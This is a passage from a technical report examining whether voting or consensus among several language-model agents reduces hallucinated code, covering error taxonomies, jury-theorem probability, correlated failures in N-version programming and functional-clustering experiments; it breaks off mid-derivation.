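# Does agreement among several language model agents reduce hallucinated code?

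## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a program from a description in ordinary language. Some of these programs look right but call a function that doesn't exist or compute something other than what the user wanted. Researchers call such output hallucinated code. One proposed remedy is to give several agents the same task and keep only what they agree on. An agent is a language model that works on a task over one or more steps, often with tools such as a code runner.

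*Hallucination to Consensus* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that consensus among agents filters out hallucinations because "hallucinations are usually inconsistent". It describes CANDOR, a system that writes unit tests for Java programs. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Language models often get the expected result wrong, so CANDOR has three agents check each one against a description of the program, and another agent settles on one answer. The survey *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering* (2024) makes a more general claim, listing cross-checking among agents as a source of reliability.

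Intuitively, agreement suggests that code is correct because correct programs all give the same outputs, while incorrect ones can go wrong in many ways. Suppose five agents each write a function that counts the working days between two dates. Given the same pair of dates, three functions return 21, one returns 22 and one returns 0. The answer 21 is probably right, because three separate mistakes are unlikely to give the same number. This inference holds only if the agents are right fairly often and their failures are close to independent, meaning that one agent's failure on an input makes another's no more likely.

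Researchers at DeepMind used the idea on a large scale in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). Their system generated up to a million programs per competition problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then ran the rest on new inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs matched. Submitting one program from each group, starting with the largest group, worked best. The team's tentative explanation was that "there are many ways solutions can be incorrect" while correct ones behave alike. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (2023) takes the same idea as the premise of its ranking method.

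Programs can agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, some ignore their input and always return 0, an empty string, or nothing. *CodeT* (2022) reports that such programs formed large groups under AlphaCode's method and made its selection noticeably worse. When several agents produce the same wrong answer, they have made a shared error, which voting cannot distinguish from a correct answer.

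CANDOR's results support the claim in a narrow setting. On a set of short Java problems, 82.4% of the expected results in tests were correct without the panel of agents, 89.6% with a majority vote and 91.0% with the full discussion. The panel's members clearly disagreed in more than 70% of cases, which is consistent with their errors being scattered. But these figures cover only expected results in tests and provide little evidence about longer programs.

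### What counts as hallucinated code

Three short examples cover most of the range. The first uses a package that doesn't exist, the second calls a function that doesn't exist, and the third contains only a logic error.

```javascript
require('dotenv-vault-lite').config();
```

```python
np.linear_regression(X, y)
```

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) sent language models requests that nobody could fulfil. One request mentioned `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that does not exist on npm, the public registry for JavaScript, and 16 of the 17 models went along with it. A developer who tries to install the package gets an error, or else whatever an attacker has since registered under that name.

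The second example comes from *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025). NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has no `linear_regression` function, so the program stops when it reaches the line that calls it. In the leap-year function, every name is real and the code runs without an error, but it gives the wrong answer for 1900 because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

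Tian, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely used classification in *CodeHalu*. They had 17 models solve programming exercises, ran the code on test cases and sorted the failures into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | The code mistakes the type or structure of its data | Asking for the eleventh item of a ten-item list |
| Naming | The code uses a variable, attribute or module that does not exist or is out of reach | The invented package and the invented function above |
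| Resource | The code needs more memory or time than it can have, or exceeds a numerical limit | A function that calls itself until memory runs out |
| Logic | The code does something other than the task, or its text collapses into repetition | The leap-year function above |

Tian and colleagues treated a failure pattern as a common hallucination if it appeared often in the code of several models. Hallucinations can still scatter within a shared pattern, because two models can both make naming errors but invent different names. A vote would separate those errors, but it fails when the models produce the same wrong output.

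Researchers disagree about whether all four types count as hallucination. Tian and colleagues include them all. They define hallucinated code as code that looks plausible but does not execute as expected or does not meet the requirements, and they treat errors that halt a program as a subset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similarly broad definition in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*. They examined the failures of six models on 230 tasks from real Python projects and included missing or wrong functionality. Conflicts with the task's requirements were the most common type in every model. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) uses a broader definition still, with categories for broken syntax and poor code quality.

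Dasu and colleagues use "hallucination" more strictly. A hallucination brings in something that does not exist or cannot be true, while a defect in an otherwise sound program is an error. Their test is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an error, since the algorithm is real and the repair is small. The leap-year function is also an error by this test. An import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because the module does not exist and debugging cannot fix that. The strict sense still covers more than missing names. Of the hallucinations they counted, 43% were programs that compile and run, where the only false claims are in the comments or the explanation.

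The distinction between hallucinations and ordinary mistakes is hard to apply in practice. Gao and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for fabricated or unsupported elements and class a typo such as `pritn` as a mistake. Yet their table of hallucinations includes a bubble sort written when the user had asked for a merge sort. According to *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, the field has no universally accepted taxonomy. Studies of faulty AI-written code don't settle the matter either, since few of those covered in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) name hallucination as the cause.

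This report uses "hallucinated code" in the broad sense, to mean code that looks plausible but refers to things that do not exist or does not do what the user asked. It does so because most experiments score programs by running tests, and, as Dasu and colleagues point out, a failed test looks the same whether the cause is a fabrication or an ordinary bug. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because a lookup in the npm registry can show whether a package exists without a vote, but no comparable registry records what a user meant a function to do.

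### How agents reach agreement

In the simplest arrangement, each agent writes its own program without communicating with the others, and a rule determines the result. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. A majority vote accepts an answer only if more than half of the agents give it. A plurality vote accepts the most common answer, even if only two out of five agents gave it. Since two programs rarely match character for character, a vote on code usually relies on behavioural agreement, which means that programs count as the same answer if they produce the same outputs when run on the same inputs.

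Agents can also talk before they answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four agents state their opinions, discuss the problem for four rounds and answer again, then took the majority final answer as the team's. In CANDOR, the deciding agent compares the other three agents' arguments and may side with the minority. Discussion lets an agent with a good argument correct the others, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence, because the agents may have copied one agent's answer.

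The last arrangement divides the work, typically among a writer, a tester and a reviewer. MetaGPT and ChatDev, two well-known examples, imitate a software company. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a more recent system, *CodeTeam*, to produce whole code repositories from a written description. Several architect agents draft competing designs, and a chief technical officer agent picks one and turns it into a contract that specifies the program's files and interfaces. Developer agents then write the files, and a quality assurance agent runs tests and sends failures back for repair.

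Agreement means something weaker in such a team, because there is only one program and it is accepted if no agent objects. Much then depends on how the tester checks it. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) distinguishes static feedback, where a tester agent gives its verdict, from dynamic feedback, where the code runs. A tester that only reads the program adds another opinion, which may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Running the code can show that it fails even when every agent has accepted it.

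### What "reduces hallucination" can mean

A system might deliver fewer wrong programs, deliver as many wrong ones as before but warn the user about them, or choose better among the candidates it has. It can make one of these improvements without the others. In an invented example, a single agent gets 62 of a user's 100 tasks right and 38 wrong. Five such agents then each write a program for every task, and the user can use the results in several ways.

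| What the user receives | Right programs | Wrong, without warning | Wrong, with warning | No program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent's program | 62 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| The same program, with a warning unless it belongs to a majority | 62 | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| A program only where a majority agrees | 60 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| The plurality's program every time | 78 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

The warnings flag 34 of the 38 wrong programs, which the user still has to repair, and also 8 right ones. Abstention, which means returning no program when agreement is too weak, cuts the wrong programs from 38 to 5, but the user gets 60 right programs, compared with 62 from the single agent. The plurality vote yields the most right programs but leaves the user with 22 wrong ones that look like all the others.

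These figures all depend on wrong answers mostly differing from one another. If all five agents had instead made the same mistake on 20 of the 35 tasks without a majority, abstention would have let through 25 wrong programs rather than 5, including 20 with unanimous support.

Choosing among candidates also has a limit, because it can succeed only if at least one candidate is correct. The AlphaCode researchers measured both how often at least one of *k* programs was correct and how often the system solved the problem when it could submit only ten of them. Even after filtering and grouping, a large gap remained between the two rates because the selection missed correct programs that the model had written.

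Abstention raises a further difficulty, because a system that refuses every request never hallucinates. Dasu and colleagues guarded against this by pairing their impossible requests with 91 similar but solvable ones. The models wrongly refused a solvable request in only one of 1,547 responses, so they were not overly cautious. A team of agents that abstains whenever its members disagree might wrongly refuse much more often.

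### What a fair test has to hold equal

Many studies compare a team of agents with one agent that makes a single attempt. The team may include a stronger model, use several times as much computation, and run code that the single agent can't. Each of these differences could improve the results even if agreement has no effect.

A team of different models should therefore be compared with its best member. Pappu and colleagues did this on general question benchmarks, none of which involved writing code, and found that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member. Mixing models can also reduce performance when the models don't discuss their answers. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined several outputs from the strongest model and beat a mixture of different models by 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following. The weaker models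 in the mixture had lowered the average quality of the outputs being combined. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) studied code review, which is closer to the task considered here, and found that single agents performed about as well as multi-agent systems and sometimes better.

The computing budget matters just as much. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for their reasoning. On questions that require several facts in sequence, the single agent came out best or level with the best at every budget except the smallest. Tran and Kiela also have a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that a team's members compute from *C* and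 pass on. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of what it has in view, and real models do not, especially when the text is long or full of distractions. It also says nothing against a gain from testing, since a test result can bring in information that was not in *C* to begin with.

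A team of agents can outperform a single agent even when both use the same amount of computation. *EvoMAS* (2026) compares several methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that a system must resolve by changing the code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, a single agent resolved 33.6% of them using 2.3 million tokens. A majority vote used 11.7 million and resolved 30.3%. EvoMAS, a method that evolves the design of the agent team, resolved 42.7% using 29 million tokens, while a single agent that kept trying until it had used the same number stayed at 33.6%. Picking the best of ten independent attempts used 40 million tokens and resolved 37.8%. The extra computation therefore explains part of the gain over one attempt, and the way the system uses it explains another part. CANDOR's published comparison doesn't control for computation, so some of its improvement from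 82.4% to 91.0% may come from using more.

Access to code execution is the easiest advantage to overlook. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested very small models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. One model on its own solved 46.7%. It solved 57.3% when it could see the error messages from running its code and try again. Letting a different model write the first draft gave 57.1%, so the whole gain came from the error messages and the second model added nothing measurable. The error messages helped mainly with undefined names and broken syntax, where the message shows the location of the fault, and rarely with logic errors. The code runner also used the benchmark's own tests as an oracle, meaning a trusted source of the right answer. A developer who asks for a new program seldom has such tests ready.

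## What probability theory says about agreement

A vote can make a group more accurate than its members even when nobody can test who is right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, argued this in 1785 for groups that choose between two answers by majority. His jury theorem assumes that every member is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent.

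Under these assumptions, exactly *k* of *n* members are right with probability

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members from *n*. Adding this up over every *k* greater than *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. With three agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if exactly two of them are right or all three are:

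3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 = 0.784.

If five agents vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is correct 83.7% of the time. With 21 agents, this rises to 97.4%. It approaches 100% as the group grows, because the share of correct votes settles close to 70%, which is a majority. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is correct only 35% of the time, and adding more agents lowers that further.

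A programming task has many possible wrong answers, which makes voting more reliable. If no two wrong programs behave alike, two matching correct programs are enough to win a plurality among five agents, and the chance of success rises from 0.837 to 0.969. The claim that hallucinations are inconsistent implies that wrong programs rarely behave alike.

Independence is hard to achieve. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that voters who never communicate can still make correlated errors because they share evidence, a language or a method. Agents that work separately still read the same task description, and copies of one model also have the same training.

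### When every agent makes the same mistake

Suppose that on 20% of tasks every agent makes the same error, perhaps because the task description is easy to misread in one way. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, so on the other 80% of tasks it is right with probability 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. If errors on those tasks are independent, three agents produce a correct majority on 95.7% of them. Over all tasks, the vote is right with probability 0.8 × 0.957 = 0.766.

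| Number of agents | Independent errors | Same error on 20% of tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.787 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.800 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.8 |

Adding agents cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 0.8, because the vote is always wrong on the tasks with the shared error. An experimenter could easily miss this limit, because the individual agents are equally accurate in both columns, and with three agents the accuracy of the votes differs by less than two percentage points.

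The shared error has a more serious effect when the system abstains unless all five agents agree. With independent errors, all five are right on 16.8% of tasks and all five are wrong on 0.2%, so at least 98% of the accepted programs are right. With the shared error, all five are right on 41% of tasks and make the same mistake on 20%, so only 67% of the accepted programs are right, which is worse than taking one agent's program without a vote. Requiring unanimity discards many tasks on which most agents were right, but none of those on which they all made the same mistake. The user would also see the agents agree on 61% of tasks instead of 17%.

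Real circumstances are less clear-cut than a fixed 20% of tasks, but more general models also have a ceiling on accuracy. *Jury Theorems* describes one in which shared circumstances sometimes help the voters and sometimes mislead them. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances are favourable, plus half the probability that they are neutral. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the corresponding floor on error, which is the probability that shared circumstances push the voters' accuracy below one half.

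Correlated errors therefore do not always impose a ceiling. If some tasks are harder than others but the agents are still right more often than not on every one, a large enough vote will eventually be right. It will just take many more agents. *Odds Law* measures the loss by an effective group size,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes among a thousand agents varies about as much as it would among ten independent ones.

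Correlation can also change how many votes a system should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of correlated voting to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and uses it to choose a threshold when wrongly accepting an output and wrongly rejecting one are not equally bad. The best threshold may not be a simple majority. For a developer who would rather get no program than a wrong one, it depends on both the agents' accuracy and how their errors are correlated.

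### What a match between two programs reveals

A user who has two matching programs wants to know how likely they are to be right. Suppose that a model works on the same task many times, and that its programs fall into groups with identical behaviour. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities of these behaviours, and let *p*c be the probability of the correct one. Two programs written independently both show behaviour *i* with probability *p*ᵢ². They agree in some way with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, and they agree on the correct behaviour with probability *p*c². Dividing one by the other gives

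P(correct, given that two agree) = *p*c² / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

The sum in the denominator includes the correct behaviour.

Two hypothetical models are each right 40% of the time. The first has sixty possible wrong behaviours, each with probability 0.01. The second has one wrong behaviour with probability 0.5 and ten more with probability 0.01 each.

| How the errors fall | Chance that two programs agree | Chance that they are right if they agree |
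|---|---:|---:|
| Sixty errors at 0.01 each | 0.166 | 0.96 |
| One error at 0.5, ten at 0.01 each | 0.411 | 0.39 |

Squaring makes rare errors almost irrelevant. The sixty scattered errors make up 60% of the first model's output but add only 0.006 to the denominator. In the second model, the single common error adds 0.25, more than the 0.16 from correct programs.

The second model's programs agree more than twice as often as the first's, but their agreement is much less reliable. The rate at which two programs disagree, which some researchers call incoherence, can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy when one error dominates. Requiring more agreement does not solve this problem. If three programs match, the chance that they are right rises above 0.99 for the first model but falls to 0.34 for the second. A plurality vote over many samples picks the model's most common behaviour, so it would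 nearly always succeed with the first model and fail with the second.

Using two different models can fix this if their most common errors differ. For a pair of models, each square in the formula becomes the product of the two models' probabilities for that behaviour. Suppose each model is right with probability 0.4, makes its own most common error with probability 0.5, and makes the other's most common error with probability 0.01. When their programs match, they are right with probability 0.94. If both models have the same most common error, that probability stays at 0.39.

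### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers faced the same problem before language models, when they wanted software reliable enough to fly aircraft. One approach was N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes a vote on their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that such programs can fail together even if the teams work in complete isolation.

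Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write which fail on input *x*. If two programs come from this population independently, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is what independent failures would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur in use.

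The leap-year function from the previous section shows why inputs are unlikely to be equally difficult. Almost any program gets 2023 right, but every program whose writer forgot the rule about centuries gets 1900 wrong. If one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one such as 1900, so another program is more likely to fail too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One accounts for 99% of use and causes no failures. The other four make up the remaining 1%, and each causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.0000336, but the actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the other fails 64% of the time.

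Eckhardt and Lee estimated how much variation in difficulty could weaken voting in practice, using distributions of difficulty that they considered plausible but had not measured. In one of them, a single program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, but the factor would be more than a hundred thousand if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

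The model also reproduces the ceiling described earlier. When more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate falls as programs are added, up to seven, and then rises, because a larger vote does better on easy inputs but worse on a few very hard ones.

The same reasoning applies to agents if the population is every program a model might write in response to a prompt, and each sample is an independent draw from it. Running the model again in a fresh session makes the draws independent, but some inputs can still be harder than others.

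The remedy that Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, analysed was to make the teams work differently, for example in different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the equation becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For agents, different methods could mean different models, prompts or languages.

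Littlewood and colleagues, however, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, although they expected using different methods to help even when the covariance is positive. But if method B's programs are much less reliable than method A's, a pair of A programs can be more reliable than a mixed pair, no matter how different the methods are.

Diversity can even make a majority vote among three programs worse. Suppose there are three hard inputs, each making up 1% of use. Method A always fails on the first and second, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each method fails 2% of the time. But two of the three methods fail on each hard input, so a vote among A, B and C fails on all three inputs, or 3% of the time.

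Lower correlation between language models' errors need not mean many fewer shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families, instead of the same one, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The proportion of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models accounted for about half of the shared error, and choosing different families did not reduce that part.

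### A formula tested on language models

Eckhardt and Lee counted two programs as failing together whenever both were wrong, even if their outputs differed. For the claim about hallucinations this distinction is essential, because a plurality vote can survive several simultaneous failures as long as the wrong answers don't match. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derived a formula that treats the two things separately. It predicts how often the most common answer in a panel of models will be right, from three measured quantities:

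- the models' average accuracy, *a*;
- the average correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if they fail independently;
- the shared-misconception rate, *s*, which is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the same wrong answer that other failing models tend to give.

The underlying model assigns each problem a probability *q* that any given member of the panel will solve it. These probabilities vary around *a*, and they vary more when ρ is higher. A model that fails gives the common wrong answer with probability *s*, and otherwise gives one that nobody else does. All *M* members therefore give the same wrong answer with probability

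*s*ᴹ × E[(1 − *q*)ᴹ],

where the average is over problems. Liu calls this the shared-error floor, since no rule that looks only at agreement can detect these errors.

Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47, the average that Liu measured between models from different families. The formula implies that all four fail on 11.4% of problems, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If half of all wrong answers are the common error, all four models give the same wrong answer on 0.7% of problems. If 90% are, they do so on 7.5%. Voting can therefore still work when models quite often fail on the same problems, as long as their wrong answers differ.

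Liu tested the formula on a panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) using seven benchmarks, none of which involved coding.

| Benchmark | Subject | Predicted accuracy of consensus | Measured accuracy | Unanimous but wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 97.5% | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 95.9% | 95.6% | 0.4% |
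| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 75.9% | 73.4% | 4.0% |
| AIME-2024 | Competition mathematics | 75.6% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 53.1% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 38.1% | 36.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 46.1% | 45.8% | 14.3% |

The predictions missed by 2.8 percentage points on average, with the largest misses on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. This is a good fit, but it was made easier by using the models' accuracy on the same problems as an input, which already narrows the range of possible panel results. It also required an extended version of the formula that measures how wrong answers divide among up to six common errors. With a single value of *s*, the average miss is 5.5 percentage points.

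The grader marked six unanimous answers on GPQA as wrong, but two of them were correct answers in a format it did not recognise. One of the other four shows how models can share a misconception. Every model followed the usual convention and reported an energy per mole, but the reference answer was per gram. Several agents might similarly fill a gap in a specification with the same default.

Liu also compared consensus with a model checking its own work. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve answers to each problem, and each method chose one. When the model scored its own answers from 0 to 10 and picked the best, it was right on 30.0% of AIME-2024. Picking the answer with the most support from the panel raised this to 56.7%, the highest accuracy possible with those candidates. Consensus beat self-scoring on all seven benchmarks, with the smallest gain, 1.3 points, on GSM8K.

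These gains reflect both the effect of agreement and the abilities of the three other models. A fairer comparison matched panels for average accuracy and varied only whether the answers came from one model or several. Panels of different models then scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher than single-model panels on AIME-2024, but on AIME-2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from 0.8 points lower to 3.6 points higher. Liu acknowledges that when the members differ greatly in strength, the vote does not beat the best member.

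A separate experiment did use code, but Liu reports no predictions from the formula for it. Four models wrote programs for the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval benchmark, and a vote chose one program per problem based on agreement in how the programs behaved. The chosen program was right on 90.9% of problems, slightly below the best single model's 93.3%. The vote was more useful for flagging likely errors. When all four programs behaved alike, the chosen one passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they differed. Even so, the percentages imply that all four programs behaved alike in 7 of the 15 cases where the chosen program was wrong. Either the models had made the same mistake or the inputs used to compare their programs had failed to show the difference.

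### What theory cannot supply

All these results depend on how often agents make the same mistake, which cannot be calculated from the formulas or from each agent's accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues consider two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements. If their errors are independent, they both wrongly accept the same 0.5% of false statements. If the more accurate model makes only errors that the other also makes, the figure is 5%, or ten times as high, although the individual error rates are the same.

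Observing how often the models agree does little to narrow the range. Gorbett and colleagues prove that when we don't know which statements are true, the only guaranteed upper limit on shared error is the rate of agreement, since everything the models agree on could be wrong. They obtain a lower limit by asking about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have made a shared error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. The method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the case.

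The older models have the same gap. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ(*x*) would take a large number of independently written programs, which no ordinary project could afford, and conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between failures instead of assuming that failures are independent. Agents can write these programs cheaply, but someone still has to know which outputs are correct. Using Liu's formula requires a few hundred problems with known answers from the relevant field, because accuracy, error correlation and the shared-misconception rate can't be measured without knowing which answers are wrong.

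A value measured in one field may not hold in another. In Liu's tests, the panel was unanimous and wrong on 0.4% of MATH-500 and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, where ten answer options per question make it easier for wrong answers to coincide. A program can go wrong in far more than ten ways, which should scatter errors, but an ambiguous specification can lead many agents to the same error. Measurements on code confirm that failures cluster. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports 429 test inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if programs failed independently.

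## Experiments that compare several programs from one model

The simplest way to use agreement on code is to have one model write many programs for the same task and compare them. Running two programs can show that they differ even when the right output is unknown, though it can't show that either is correct.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Most versions of the method follow the same steps:

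1. Ask the model for *n* programs, each in a fresh session.
2. Ask it for *m* test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
4. Put programs in the same group if their outputs match on every input.
5. If the largest group contains at least a chosen share of the programs, return one program from it. Otherwise return nothing.

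Suppose a model writes five programs to decide whether a year is a leap year, and the test inputs are 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000.

| Program | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: applies all the rules | no | yes | no | yes |
| B: applies the same rules in a different order | no | yes | no | yes |
| C: checks only whether 4 divides the year | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D: rejects every century year | no | yes | no | no |
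| E: calls `calendar.is_leap_year`, which does not exist | error | error | error | error |

Programs A and B form the largest group, so a plurality vote returns one of them, and both are correct. A system that requires half of the programs to agree returns nothing. If the only inputs had been 2023 and 2024, programs A, B, C and D would have formed one group, and either method might have returned C with 80% support.

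The choice of inputs therefore matters a lot. If two programs differ on a share δ of all inputs, the probability that none of *m* random inputs will reveal the difference is (1 − δ)ᵐ. Programs A and C differ on three years in every 400, or 0.75%, so the chance of missing the difference is 47% with 100 random years and 2% with 500.

### Functional clustering

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, tested this method on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder problems from programming contests. For five models, they set the threshold so that the system delivered as many correct programs as a single attempt would on average. The table gives the results on LiveCodeBench as percentages of tasks. The figures for single attempts and abstention were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

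| Model | Right programs | Wrong programs, single attempt | Wrong programs, with clustering | No program, with clustering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8 | 32.2 | 11.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5 | 33.5 | 9.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.0 | 54.0 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 63.1 | 4.1 | 59.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7 | 78.3 | 12.3 | 66.0 |

With GPT-4.1, clustering removed almost three quarters of the wrong programs without reducing the number of right ones. The system had no expected outputs to check against, so this is strong evidence that programs that agree are more likely to be correct. However, the system used far more computation than a single attempt, and some wrong programs still agreed with many others. About one in eight of the programs it returned with GPT-4.1 was wrong, and more than one in three with Claude 3 Haiku.

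The paper's main results come from a pool of 100 programs per task, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku, so they partly reflect agreement between two models. Across 219 LiveCodeBench tasks, 34.0% of the programs in the pool were right on average. Returning a program from the largest group raised this to 49.3%. At least one of the 100 programs was right on 66.7% of tasks, so this method achieved a little under half of the possible improvement.

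Ravuri and Amarasinghe then let the system abstain, and excluded seven tasks that have several valid outputs. At the strictest threshold, the system returned programs for 15.6% of the remaining 212 tasks, and none was wrong. At a looser threshold, it solved 36.8% of the tasks with a reported error rate of 2%, and returned no program for about 61%. These figures are consistent only if the 2% is a share of all 212 tasks. In that case, the system returned 78 correct programs and three or four wrong ones, so 4% to 5% of the returned programs were wrong.

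The strictest threshold produced no errors, but only 33 programs passed it, and that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9% at the 95% confidence level. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds using the same tasks on which they report the results, so the error rate on new tasks could be higher.

They also derive a guarantee about the size of a group, which improves exponentially with the number of programs but does not cover whether the group is correct. If 40% of the programs the model would write share a behaviour, the probability that at least 60 of 100 samples show it is at most 0.0003. But a mistake shared by 70% of the programs the model would write will almost certainly pass the same threshold, and taking more samples makes this even more likely.

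Such mistakes occurred on HumanEval, where GPT-4o alone wrote the programs. The system solved 85.2% of tasks, about as many as a single attempt, but four wrong programs passed the threshold. In each case GPT-4o had misread the task description. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model gave correct programs with high agreement. However, they knew the right answers when they wrote those sentences, and a user who hasn't noticed the ambiguity wouldn't know to add one.

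Ravuri and Amarasinghe conclude that clustering removes nearly all random hallucinations and leaves only misunderstandings. Their own analysis of LiveCodeBench is less favourable. They examined every task on which the largest group was wrong and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| The program was too slow | 52 |
| The program was incomplete or had a one-line mistake | 22 |
| The model chose an unsuitable algorithm | 17 |
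| The model overlooked a constraint in the description | 14 |
| The task had several valid outputs | 7 |

The method compares outputs, so it was not designed to catch slow programs. The 22 incomplete programs and small mistakes are more damaging to the claim, since these errors should differ from program to program. With the tasks in the last three rows of the table excluded, the system could solve 78 tasks without an error. Excluding those 22 as well raised this to 107. The model had therefore repeated at least one simple mistake often enough to form a group as large as the correct groups on some of the other tasks.

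### What disagreement proves

Disagreement between two programs is firmer evidence than agreement, because if a task has only one correct output for each input, two programs that give different outputs for the same input cannot both be right. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this to derive a lower bound on how often a model is wrong.

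They define incoherence, *I*, as the probability that two programs written independently for the same task give different outputs on an input drawn from typical use. Let *E* be the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. Whenever the outputs differ, the first program is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

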